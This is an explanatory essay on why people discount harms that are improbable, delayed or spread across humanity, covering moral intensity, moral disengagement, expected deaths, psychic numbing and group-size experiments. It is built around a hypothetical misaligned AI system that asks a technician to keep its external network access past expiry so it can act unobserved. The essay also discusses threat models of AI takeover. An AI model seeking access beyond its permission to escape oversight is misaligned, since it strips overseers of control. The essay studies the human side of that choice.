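# Discounting harms that are improbable, delayed or spread across humanity

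## What is discounted, and how to calculate a small added risk

People often give a harm less weight when it is uncertain, in the future, or spread thinly across a very large number of people. Psychologists study this habit in experiments, and philosophers and economists argue about whether any of it can be defended. The question is hardest when a single act has all three features. Knowingly helping a dangerous AI system is an example, because it carries a small chance of a future catastrophe for everybody.

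A technician is working the night shift at a company that runs a large AI system. The system has a permission that lets it reach machines outside its usual network. The permission expires at midnight, and the system sends her a message requesting that she leave it in place until morning. She knows from internal test reports that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. She also knows that a few more hours of access would give it slightly more freedom to act where no one is watching. Granting the request will almost certainly have no consequences, but it makes an AI takeover a little more likely, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die.

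If the technician agrees, she is a helper, meaning a person who knowingly does something that raises the chance of a takeover by a misaligned AI. If the system had fooled her, the interesting questions would be about deception and security. But she knows what she is dealing with, so she needs some other way to feel at ease with the favour. An obvious way is to think that the chance is tiny, that any trouble is years away, that her part is trivial, and that any harm will fall on humanity at large rather than on anyone in particular.

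### Moral intensity

Most of that thought corresponds to items on a list that Thomas Jones drew up in 1991. Jones held that ethical decisions in organisations depend on the issue as well as on the person who faces it. He called this property of the issue its moral intensity, roughly how strongly the situation calls for a moral response, and split it into six components. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his definitions, which the table paraphrases and applies to the technician.

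| Component | What Jones meant by it | The technician's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | The sum of the harm to all victims | Up to the death of everyone alive |
| Probability of effect | The chance that the act takes place and causes the predicted harm | Very small |
| Temporal immediacy | How soon the harm begins | Perhaps years away |
| Concentration of effect | For a harm of a given total size, higher when fewer people bear it | As low as it can be, since everyone bears the risk |
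| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is wrong | Unclear, since few people have faced such a request |
| Proximity | How near the person feels to the victims | Mostly strangers, but also her family and herself |

The first four are the dimensions along which she might discount the harm. Two of them, magnitude and concentration, depend on the number of victims. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, a study of how people judge harm to one victim and to several, quotes Jones's illustration of magnitude, that an injury to 1,000 people is a greater consequence than the same injury to 10. Concentration falls as the same total harm is divided among more people, so it is lower when a thousand people are ill for a day each than when one person is ill for a thousand days. An act that endangers everybody therefore ranks very high on magnitude and very low on concentration, and a person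 who wants to think little of it can focus on its low concentration.

Jones's list doesn't include how small her own share is, because his components describe the issue and not her place in it. Her share therefore needs separate treatment.

Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, sorted 125 empirical papers by how each of these components related to four stages of an ethical decision: noticing the issue, judging it, forming an intention and acting. Only magnitude and social consensus had a consistent positive association. Immediacy, concentration and probability, three of the four dimensions that matter for the technician, had a moderate one, and proximity had a weak one. A positive association means only that people tend to take a graver issue more seriously. They could still take an issue a thousand times graver only slightly more seriously.

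### Minimising consequences

Jones's components describe the situation a person faces. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, described how people in such a situation can act against their own moral standards without self-reproach, which he called moral disengagement. In his account, people watch their own conduct, compare it with their standards, and approve of themselves or reproach themselves accordingly. This restrains them mostly in advance, because they expect to think badly of themselves if they act. But the restraint works only when something activates it. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, set out four points at which a person can keep it inactive without changing her standards.

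One of the four is the consequences of the act. The other three are the conduct itself, her agency and the victims. She can tell herself the conduct is worthy or give it a harmless name. She can shift responsibility to a superior or spread it among many contributors. She can also blame the victims or regard them as less than human.

Minimising consequences is a form of disengagement in which a person ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm an act does. According to Bandura, people who harm others for personal gain or under social pressure avoid facing the harm or minimise it, and if that fails they can try to discredit the evidence. They may also remember benefits better than harms. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) cites experiments from the 1960s in which people readily recalled the benefits they had been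 told an act had, but were worse at recalling its harmful effects. Bandura also thought it was easier to harm others when their suffering is out of sight and when the act is far from its effects in space and time. The technician will see no victim tonight, and most likely there will never be one. If a takeover did result, it would be about as far from her keyboard as an effect can be.

This is hard to apply to the technician, quite apart from how the theory has fared in tests. Many of Bandura's examples concern obvious harm, such as the napalm bombing of a village, so a person who calls it small is deceiving himself. The technician's risk really is small. If she puts it at one in a million, she may be right, and then she has minimised nothing. She starts to minimise when she treats a one-in-a-million chance as no chance at all. To tell whether she is doing that, one has to know how much harm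 a one-in-a-million chance amounts to.

### Expected deaths

The added risk, written Δp, is the chance of the catastrophe if she does the favour minus the chance if she refuses. The background level drops out. If the chance of a takeover is 10 percent without the favour and 10.0001 percent with it, Δp is one in a million, and it would be the same if the two figures were 1 percent and 1.0001 percent. Then

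expected deaths = Δp × f × N

where f is the share of people who would die in a takeover and N is the number of people alive. Take Δp as one in a million, f as 1 (everyone dies) and N as 8.2 billion:

0.000001 × 1 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200

If half of humanity would die, f is 0.5 and the result is 4,100.

The figure of 8,200 deaths is an average, not a possible outcome of the favour. If the technician did the favour in each of a million copies of the world, it would on average make no difference in 999,999 of them and bring about a takeover that kills 8.2 billion people in the other. That averages 8,200 deaths per favour. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an essay on the obstacles to doing good effectively, lists expected value and marginal thinking among the counter-intuitive concepts needed to do the most good. The technician needs expected value to take the average and marginal thinking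 to subtract the risk that was already there.

If f is 1, a Δp of one in a million adds 8,200 expected deaths and a Δp of one in ten billion adds 0.82, though in ordinary speech both probabilities are "practically nothing". A favour adds less than one expected death only if its Δp is below one in 8.2 billion.

Δp is the weak point of this calculation, because nobody can measure how much one night's network access adds to the risk to humanity. One in a million is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. If it is ten times too high, so is the result. The formula also leaves out people not yet born and any good the favour might do.

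### How many would die

Setting f at 1 assumes that a takeover kills everyone, and people who think about AI risk disagree about that.

An AI takeover could cause mass death in a few ways. The system might kill people to make the takeover easier or safer. A system only a little more capable than humanity as a whole has reason to guard against countermoves such as missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, so on this argument a weaker system could well be more lethal than a stronger one. People might also die as a side effect if the system expands industry as fast as it can, because the environmental damage could make the Earth unliveable even though the system doesn't aim to harm anyone. Or its goals might include doing something to people that amounts to killing them, though that seems less likely than the other two.

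However, a system that could go on to use the resources of other stars and galaxies would give up little by keeping people alive. Doing so might delay it by months and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A slight concern for humans, or a bargain with another party that cares about them, could then be enough to save them.

Much of the disagreement is about what "slight concern" means. It could mean a willingness to spend a tiny fraction of one's resources on something, however rich one becomes, and a system with that kind of concern would keep humans alive. It could also mean a weak preference that competes with every other use of the same resources. Even a billionth of a very rich system's resources is an enormous amount, and a system with only a weak preference might always find a use it ranks higher. No one knows which kind of concern, if either, training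 would produce. Optimists also point to human coups, which often kill only a small part of the population. The reply is that coup leaders usually need people to rule, and an AI system would not.

None of this rests on observation, so f is best treated as an average over scenarios. If there is a one-in-four chance that everyone dies, and 35 percent die otherwise, f is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.51, and the technician's favour adds roughly 4,200 expected deaths. With an f of 0.1, it would still add 820. The dispute over f matters a great deal for what a takeover would be like, but it changes the result much less than uncertainty about Δp does, which could easily span several factors of ten. Even if f were zero, a takeover would be a disaster, because the survivors would have permanently lost control of their future.

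### A thin risk of a total harm

Dividing 8,200 expected deaths among 8.2 billion people gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death. The technician's favour therefore partly resembles a diffuse harm, one whose total is large but whose share for each affected person is small. When a company overcharges every customer by a cent, each customer actually loses only a cent. With the favour, only the risk to each person is small. If the takeover happens and kills everyone, each person suffers a large harm. It is easy to slip from saying that the risk is "spread so thin that nobody would feel it" to saying the same of the harm, which is false.

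Suppose a factory releases a pollutant that gives each of 8.2 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as with the favour. But the pollutant would kill about 8,200 people, and nearly always between 7,900 and 8,500, while the favour would almost certainly kill no one and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. It isn't obvious that the two acts are equally bad, as they would be if only expected deaths mattered. The technician, unlike the factory owner, can truthfully say that she will probably never have hurt anybody. On the other hand, the pollutant would leave people alive to mourn the dead and compensate their families, and the takeover might leave no one.

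### Two separate questions

How people treat harms like these is a separate question from whether they are making a mistake. A case in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* shows the difference. A swindler named Barry Hunt took money from several people across the United States, and one of them, Elaine Nelson, lost everything she had. The paper treats it as beyond doubt that, from a legal or normative standpoint, Hunt is more culpable because he had other victims as well. To find out whether people who hear about the other victims judge him more harshly, one has to ask them. *Understanding Ethical Diversity* (2015), an article on ethical disagreement in organisations, makes the general point that how people reach ethical decisions does not imply how they should, and it is also true that a sound principle is no evidence that anyone follows it.

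The formula helps to distinguish the two, because it already gives an improbable harm less weight. A technician who treats a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as a millionth as bad as the catastrophe itself is applying the formula correctly. If she then rounds the millionth down to zero, she makes a second reduction, and that one needs a defence. The formula has no term for time, so any reduction for delay departs from it. So does caring less about each further victim as the number grows. Some of these departures may be reasonable, and some philosophers would dispute that expected deaths are the right standard.

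No one appears to have studied people who knowingly help a misaligned AI. The experiments concern other people and other harms, so any conclusion about the technician's state of mind is an inference from them.

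## Why concern does not keep pace with the number of victims

The technician may accept that her favour adds 8,200 expected deaths and still not mind it even ten times as much as one death. Her feelings may not grow with the number of deaths, and the amount she would pay to prevent them may not either. Psychologists have separate terms for these two failures, which often appear together.

Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling for each victim, and sometimes of total feeling, as the number of victims grows. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term for survivors of the Hiroshima bombing, who said they very quickly "ceased to feel". Scope insensitivity means valuing the prevention of a harm at nearly the same amount whatever its size. Either can occur without the other. A health official can feel nothing for the people a vaccine will save and still fund it in proportion to their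 number, while a donor can weep over a famine and give the same 20 dollars she gave after a house fire.

### A curve that flattens and a curve that falls

If every life counts the same, preventing N deaths is worth N times as much as preventing one. Researchers often describe people who fall short of this with a power function:

v(N) = N^α

The value v of preventing N deaths can be modeled as v = N^α, where preventing one death is worth 1. If α is 1, value grows in proportion to the number of deaths prevented, and if α is 0, the number makes no difference. Between 0 and 1, value keeps rising, but each additional death prevented adds less. With α at 0.5, preventing 100 deaths is worth 10 times as much as preventing one, and preventing 10,000 is worth 100 times as much, so each of the 10,000 counts on average for a hundredth as much as a single death.

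The same curve makes a rescue worth less in a larger disaster. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) compare cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 with cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. With α at 0.5, the first is worth √2,000 − √1,000, or about 13.1, and the second √99,000 − √98,000, or about 1.6, so saving a thousand lives is worth about eight times as much in the smaller disaster. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, where a light four times as intense may look only twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues therefore call this pattern "psychophysical numbing", to distinguish it from Lifton's loss of feeling, which they think helps survivors and rescue workers cope.

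Value might also peak at a single victim and then fall. For example, a donor might give 30 crowns when she sees one hungry child but only 24 when she sees two. No positive α can produce this pattern, because N^α always rises with N. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on charitable giving, describes the flattening curve as one plus one making less than two, and the falling curve as one plus one making less than one.

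Taken literally, a curve that falls as the number of victims rises implies that a donor would rather help one child than two. Hardly anyone would say that if asked, so the curve makes sense only as a description of what people do when they see one group at a time.

### The same rescue in a small camp and a large one

Fetherstonhaugh and his co-authors tested the flattening curve in 1994, when more than a million people had fled the war in Rwanda. They paid 162 students at the University of Oregon to judge whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire. The plane could keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, whether a camp held 11,000 refugees or 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They said they would send the plane in 93 percent of the small-camp cases and 59 percent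 of the large-camp cases. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who believed the plane would save more people in a small camp, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

There are other good reasons to prefer a small camp. Too little water could start a riot in a large, desperate crowd, and people there might catch the disease again. If the students had reasoned this way, they should have marked the plane down most in large camps with little other aid, but they didn't. An earlier study of 54 students makes this explanation even less likely. When the researchers asked directly whether it was better to save 4,500 lives in the smaller or the larger camp, 44 percent said the smaller. Nearly all of them knew that the number of lives was the same, and only one student mentioned riots.

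It is less clear that the students were using a curved scale of value. They read in the questionnaire that the plane would meet 45 percent of the water shortage in a small camp and 2 percent in a large one, so they may simply have been judging percentages. Jenni and Loewenstein similarly concluded that people give more help to identified victims mainly because a high proportion of those at risk can be saved in such cases.

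It matters for the technician which of these is right. If people respond to proportions, a threat to everyone alive ought to alarm them, because it endangers the whole group. But refusing the favour would lower the chance of a takeover only from 10.0001 percent to 10 percent, about a hundred-thousandth of the risk, and someone who thinks in proportions could consider that reduction negligible.

In another study, Fetherstonhaugh and his co-authors asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation and to state how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve 10 million dollars. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65 percent of the students required the treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people, and their median requirement rose from 9,000 lives for the least deadly disease to 100,000 for the deadliest. Another 28 percent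 valued lives equally across the three diseases, giving the same number for each, and their median was only 100.

The same students then saw the three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save: 10,000 for the disease with the fewest victims, 15,000 for the middle one and 20,000 for the one with the most. More than 60 percent ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16 percent by the proportion saved. Most people can apparently rank numbers of lives correctly when they see them together. The technician, however, sees only one request on her screen, with no smaller or larger harm to compare it with.

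### How flat the curve is

Estimates of α vary so much that it can hardly be a fixed feature of the mind. Fetherstonhaugh and his co-authors report an exponent of 0.32 from a study by Summers and others, in which people judged the size of losses in various wars. But they also say that nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as great a loss, which would need an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.32, the loss would seem only twice as great, so the figure is uncertain. When the researchers presented the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, making the perceived loss almost proportional to the number of deaths.

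In the best-known study of this kind, William Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay for nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. Some read that 2,000 birds a year were affected, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The largest number of birds was a hundred times the smallest, but the average offer was only a tenth higher, which implies an α of about 0.02.

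In a 1999 paper, Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade suggested that people asked what they would pay to save birds picture a typical incident, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that their offer depends mostly on how they feel about that picture. Two hundred thousand birds call up the same picture as two thousand, so people value the typical victim and neglect the count. This explanation fits an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people who saw photographs gave about as much for one panda as for four. It would also help explain why ranking treatments side by side makes such a difference, because the pictures are then much alike while the counts differ.

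Christopher Olivola offers a different explanation in an article for the British Academy. He proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they know of. Most deadly events kill very few people and only a few kill many, so a rise from 2 deaths to 20 overtakes a great many remembered events, while a rise from 20,000 to 200,000 overtakes almost none. For the same reason, he expects a medium-sized disaster to shock people more in countries unused to mass deaths, such as Britain.

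Economists have objected to the bird study and to the general lesson drawn from it. Richard Carson, who has long defended surveys that ask people what they would pay for public goods, argued that people offer more for a larger benefit when the survey is well designed. If he is right, an α of 0.02 reflects a poor survey more than human nature. Money is also an imperfect measure of concern because budgets are limited. To be consistent, a household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, and few could afford that, so the curve flattens even for somebody who cares about every bird equally.

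These are good reasons not to infer people's values directly from their offers, but they don't show that concern grows in proportion to the number of victims. A survey's results count as sensitive to scope if people reliably offer more for the larger benefit, so with enough respondents, a rise from $80 to $88 would qualify. The Oregon students also weren't spending their own money when they rated the plane.

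To remove the influence of personal wealth, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine that they were a British minister with up to £100,000 for each of several flood-protection projects. On average they allotted £13,175 to save one person in Britain and about £76,000 to save 10,812, or £7.04 per person. That implies an α of about 0.19. The £100,000 limit makes this figure nearly worthless, because with £13,175 allotted to save one person, even the maximum for the largest project would have given an α of only 0.22.

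The smaller projects are more informative because proportional spending on five people would have come to about £66,000, well under the £100,000 limit. Participants allotted about £15,000 on average. But two or three of the 25 gave the full £100,000 in the small-number conditions. If two gave that much for one life, they would account for £8,000 of the £13,175 average, and they could not have given more for five. The experiment supports a flattening curve, but its exponent is uncertain.

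### One child or several

The case that concern falls as the number of victims grows rests mainly on studies of donations to children. Kogut and Ritov asked people to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total cost in both cases. People gave far more for the single child. In *If I Look At The Mass*, Slovic concludes that people who would make a great effort to rescue one person often become indifferent to that person as one of many, and he suggests that this partly explains why good people ignore genocide. He still argued in the 2024 paper *Valuing life* that a life loses its value when it is part of a larger tragedy.

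*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) examined how many victims it takes for concern to begin to fall. The researchers showed 208 Swedish students a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both, and asked how much of 70 crowns they would give. The students offered an average of 37.7 crowns for one child and 26.3 for the two together. They also felt better about giving to one child, which statistically accounted for the difference in the amounts offered.

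The money in that experiment was hypothetical. When another 168 students could give away 70 crowns they had just earned, they gave an average of 24.5 crowns for one child and 21.5 for two, a difference that is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. In a third experiment, 107 students saw one, two and eight children in turn and gave an average of 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 crowns. This decline was statistically significant but small. Whether the total falls or stays flat makes little difference to each child. Eight children sharing an unchanged 24.9 crowns would get 3.1 each, and they actually got 2.7.

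The fall also disappears when the children are presented as a family. In a hypothetical version with 131 students, Västfjäll and his co-authors showed groups of two and eight children either as strangers in separate photographs or as a family in one photograph.

| Number of children | Average offer, strangers (crowns) | Average offer, one family (crowns) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31.8 | |
| Two | 25.9 | 32.9 |
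| Eight | 20.0 | 32.1 |

People offered as much to a family of eight as to a single child. This is not proportional, but it suggests that the number itself was not what lowered the offers. People seem to respond to one thing they can picture, whether a child or a family. These experiments can't show whether anyone pictures "humanity" that way.

The technician is not deciding whether to rescue anyone, so donations don't fit her case well. One of the experiments by Västfjäll and his colleagues came closer. They asked 559 students at the University of Oregon to choose between two plans for responding to the derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals. Under the safer plan, 40 or 60 people would die with equal probability, an average of 50. Under the riskier plan, either 150 people or none would die, also with equal probability, an average of 75. About half the students chose the riskier plan,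 and many said they were attracted by the chance that nobody would die.

The researchers then changed the "none" to one death, that of an engineer identified by a picture and the name John Davis. This raised the average by half a death, and support for the riskier plan dropped to 34 percent. Support was 33 percent with two named engineers and 40 percent with three, though the last rise was small enough to be due to chance. No group of students considered one unnamed death, so these results don't show that one identified victim outweighs 25 additional expected deaths. The drop may have come mostly from losing the prospect of zero deaths. The technician has that prospect, since her favour will almost certainly harm nobody, and she has no identified victim to weigh against it.

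### Failed replications

Much of this research concerns the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a specific person in need than to a large, vaguely described group with the same need. In the classic experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave much more to help a girl named Rokia than to relieve a famine described in statistics. Maier and colleagues later repeated this experiment and did not find the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) likewise reports no difference in effectiveness between charitable appeals about one victim and those about many.

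Reviews of the whole literature are more mixed. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled studies of identifiable victims up to 2015 and found a small overall effect, which was larger for photographs of children in poverty who were not to blame for their situation. Those are the conditions in which the effect first became famous. Butts and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of the number of victims, and *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites their work as evidence that the motivation to help declines as more people need it. This is substantial evidence against one or two null results, but it is weaker if experiments that found no effect were less likely to be published, a common problem in this kind of research.

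The failed replications cast more doubt on the idea that concern falls as the number of victims grows than on the idea that it levels off. If appeals for one victim and for many raise the same amount, people aren't giving less to help the many, but they aren't giving more either, which is scope insensitivity in its plainest form. The evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that concern usually grows much more slowly than the number of victims, and in some settings may shrink.

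### What people feel when the numbers grow

None of this yet shows that feeling itself goes numb. Västfjäll and his colleagues recorded activity in the cheek muscle used in smiling, a sign of pleasant feeling, while students looked at the children. This activity was strongest for one child and dropped sharply at two. Unpleasant feelings did not decline and, if anything, rose a little with the number of children. So in their experiments, the warmth that makes giving attractive weakened. Guilt and dread are the feelings that would hold the technician back, and the study gives no reason to think that those fade.

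Cameron and Payne propose a more deliberate process, in which people expect large-scale suffering to distress them and so turn their attention away. Västfjäll and colleagues think their own data fit this explanation poorly, because distress did not predict who gave less. Bhatia and colleagues found other evidence that unpleasant emotions fade as deaths increase. In the news stories and social media posts they analysed, fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. However, texts about single deaths often describe crimes, which would make people angry anyway.

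Brain imaging has not settled why concern does not keep pace with the number of victims. For *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020) scanned 21 young German speakers while they listened to 20 short news stories. Some stories were distressing and some were neutral, and each concerned either one person or many. A region at the front of the brain that other studies link with taking someone's perspective responded more strongly to stories about one person, even neutral ones such as a story about a museum guide who copied artworks. The response of the right anterior insula, which researchers associate with sharing other people's emotions, varied with how distressing a story was but not with the number of people in it. A few other regions responded more strongly to stories about one person only when the stories were distressing.

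The study is good evidence that, unsurprisingly, one mind is easier to imagine than thousands. Because it included no opportunity to help anyone, it is weak evidence that people care less about the thousands.

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler scanned the brains of 25 participants as they read 200 headlines about real people in danger of dying, from one person to tens of thousands, in Britain or abroad. Two seconds after each headline, participants learned whether the people had lived or died. In other trials, which put lottery credits at risk, several brain regions responded more strongly when more credits were at stake. For people in Britain, the researchers found no region where the response grew with the number at risk and many where it shrank. For people abroad, the response was mostly highest between 2 and 500 people, but the researchers tested for this pattern only after seeing it in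 their plots.

In the same study, however, three brain regions linked with emotion at other people's pain responded more strongly to deaths than to survival, and this difference grew with the number of victims. Afterwards, participants also rated headlines about more people as more upsetting. The same participants allotted more money in total to larger groups, so a weaker response in the scanner did not stop them from valuing a larger rescue more highly.

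*To empathize with a group or an individual*, a 2025 experiment, found no significant difference in distress between looking at a group and looking at one person. The experiment used neutral faces with no story attached, and hardly anyone felt distressed in either case.

Nearly all these victims are strangers, but the technician would herself be a victim of a takeover. *The Risks We Dread* argues that fear for one's own community works differently from pity for other communities, because losing one's community threatens one's own survival. It predicts that fear rises as the number of people a risk would kill goes from 10 to 100, then stays about the same at 1,000. If that is right, she may dread a takeover a good deal, but no more than losing everyone she knows.

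### The death of everyone

In human extinction, the number of victims can't grow any further, and something besides the number is at stake. Most people think it would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and between 66 and 70 percent of respondents called extinction bad. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

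They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Answering about the city first lowered the median threshold for humanity from 20 percent to 9.5 percent.

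Here too, a comparison makes people more sensitive to scale, but their concern remains far from proportional. Humanity is about 8,200 times as large as the city, so someone who would make a 50 percent risk to the city the top priority should, counting only deaths, do the same for a 0.006 percent risk to humanity. The lower threshold had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between preventing extinction and goals such as health care or education. In a further experiment with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value had no detectable effect on this division either. Coleman and his co-authors suspect that such priorities are fairly fixed and don't come from a calculation, though they allow that people may feel a stronger duty towards those suffering now.

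The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether going from peace to the first war is worse than going from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was worse because survivors of the first war could rebuild, whereas extinction would end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

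Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, which makes recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, the death of 80 percent and the death of everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which of the two steps was the greater increase in badness. With the plain wording, only 23 percent in Britain and 19 percent in the United States chose the step from 80 percent to everyone.

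That majority answer is not necessarily an example of numbing, though it is sometimes used as one. Four times as many people die in the first step as in the second, so someone whose concern was exactly proportional to the number of deaths would agree with the majority. Someone whose concern grew more slowly as deaths increased would agree even more firmly, since with α at 0.5, the death of 80 percent is already 89 percent as bad as the death of all. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish proportional concern from numbing. It does show that most people leave out the lost future, as the formula for expected deaths also does.

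Schubert and his co-authors then varied the wording. One version was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover and have a long future if 80 percent of people died, but not if everyone did. In the last, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The table gives the share of each group who found the step to extinction greater. The final column shows the results for a small group of people whose main cause is reducing such risks.

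| Wording | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working to reduce extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to draw attention away from the immediate suffering, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share. In the United States the result for sterility was just short of statistical significance. The reminder contained nothing people could not have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many had not thought about the future when they first answered. The promise of a very good future had the largest effect, but it also supplied new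 information, so it is weaker evidence of what people overlook.

Schubert concludes that views about extinction are rather unstable, partly because most people have given the subject little thought. The technician may have given it more, since she works with the system and has read the reports. People who work to reduce extinction risk didn't need a reminder to see extinction as uniquely bad, but they may have taken up that work because they already saw it that way. If the technician thinks more like the general public, she will tend to judge a takeover by how many people it kills. A takeover that left most people alive but permanently ended human control would then seem less serious to her than it is.

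## Harm spread thinly over many people

In the experiments on donations and rescue plans, participants decided how much to help people whose misfortune they hadn't caused. The technician, by contrast, would herself impose a risk on everyone, and her only benefit would be not having to refuse a request. Economists have studied choices closer to hers, in which an act benefits one or two people and slightly harms each of many others.

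### Games with one payer and with many

Heiner Schumacher, Iris Kesternich, Michael Kosfeld and Joachim Winter designed a game to study this and published the results as *One, Two, Many* (2017). A decider chooses how many units of a good to provide. The good benefits a receiver, who starts poorer than everyone else, and in some versions it also benefits the decider. A group of payers bears the cost. Each payer loses the same amount per unit regardless of group size, so 32 payers together lose 32 times as much as one. The researchers ran the game with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 payers.

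In *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2016) report on games in which a decider chose how many units to provide, and each unit benefited a few people at the expense of one or more payers. Deciders provided much less with four payers than with one, but average provision then stayed level up to 32 payers. A decider who cared about the total cost would have provided less each time the group grew. In one game with 32 payers, each unit gave 1 to the decider and 1 to the receiver and took 1 from each payer. Deciders chose 5.6 units on average, which created total benefits of 11.2 and total costs of 179.2.

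Selfishness alone could produce a result like this, so the researchers also ran games in which only the decider or only the receiver gained. They were looking for people who gave some weight to everyone's payoff but ignored how many people paid. About 40 percent of subjects did this when only the decider gained, and about as many when only the receiver did. Schumacher and his co-authors estimate that around 65 percent ignored group size in at least one of the two cases. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.63 they report between the two behaviors, because two groups of 40 percent cover 65 percent only if they overlap no more than they would by chance. If the correlation describes membership of the two groups, the share is closer to half.

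Some people ignored the size of the group even though they were generous to individuals. About a quarter of those who shared most generously with a single poor receiver also took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and spread over many people.

### Deciders with nothing to gain

The same team ran an earlier experiment with different group sizes, reported in *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014). In it, 383 students at the University of Munich played games with 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers. The decider and each payer started with 15 tokens and the receiver with 5, and each token was worth half a euro. Every student chose a number of units from 0 to 10 in a series of games, and the researchers then drew one game and one decider from each group to determine earnings. The screen showed what each payer and the group as a whole would get, so nobody had to work out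 the total.

The table gives average provision in two of the games. In both, each unit cost every payer one token. In the first game, the decider earned one token per unit and the receiver earned about the same. In the second, only the receiver earned anything.

| Payers | Units provided, decider gains | Units provided, decider gains nothing | Tokens the payers lose when the decider gains nothing |
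|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.62 | 4.98 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.92 | 3.27 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 5.84 | 3.32 | 19.9 |
| 40 | 5.69 | 3.40 | 136.0 |

Deciders who gained nothing provided less overall, but whether three people or forty paid made just as little difference to their choices. With forty payers, their average choice took €68 from the payers to give the receiver €1.70, even though choosing zero would have cost the deciders nothing.

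Some of the students may have been acting on a principle. Someone who wants only to make the poorest person as well off as possible should provide five units in the second game, however many payers there are, because that leaves the receiver and every payer with 10 tokens each. About a third of the students came closest to this principle, judging by how they shared money in simpler games, and they provided between 3.7 and 5 units at every group size. But most students had looked selfish in the simpler games, and a selfish person has no reason to provide anything in this one. They still provided 4.88 units with one payer, 3.52 with three and 2.94 with forty. Only those who had shown a strong concern for the group's total earnings nearly stopped providing once there were three payers, and there were just 22 of them across the three larger group sizes.

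Each student's choice was also less likely to count in a larger group, which might have made people careless. The researchers checked this with games in which the payers lost nothing, and students' giving in those games didn't vary with group size.

### A ceiling on the payers' weight

Schumacher and his co-authors describe this behaviour with a model. Leaving out a common factor, the decider acts as if she were maximising

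s·D^ρ + r·R^ρ + w(n)·P^ρ

where D, R and P are the payoffs of the decider, the receiver and one payer. The weights s and r are fixed. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, which makes an extra token count for more when it goes to someone who has few. The new element is w(n), the weight of the payers as a group. With one payer it equals r, so a lone payer counts as much as the receiver. As the number of payers n grows, w(n) rises, but only towards a ceiling.

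Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.6, r is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4. A single victim then has a weight of 0.2, and forty victims have a combined weight of 0.4, or 0.01 each. Once the group's weight is near the ceiling, more victims add practically nothing. The power function N^α from the previous section also makes each further victim count for less, but it rises without limit.

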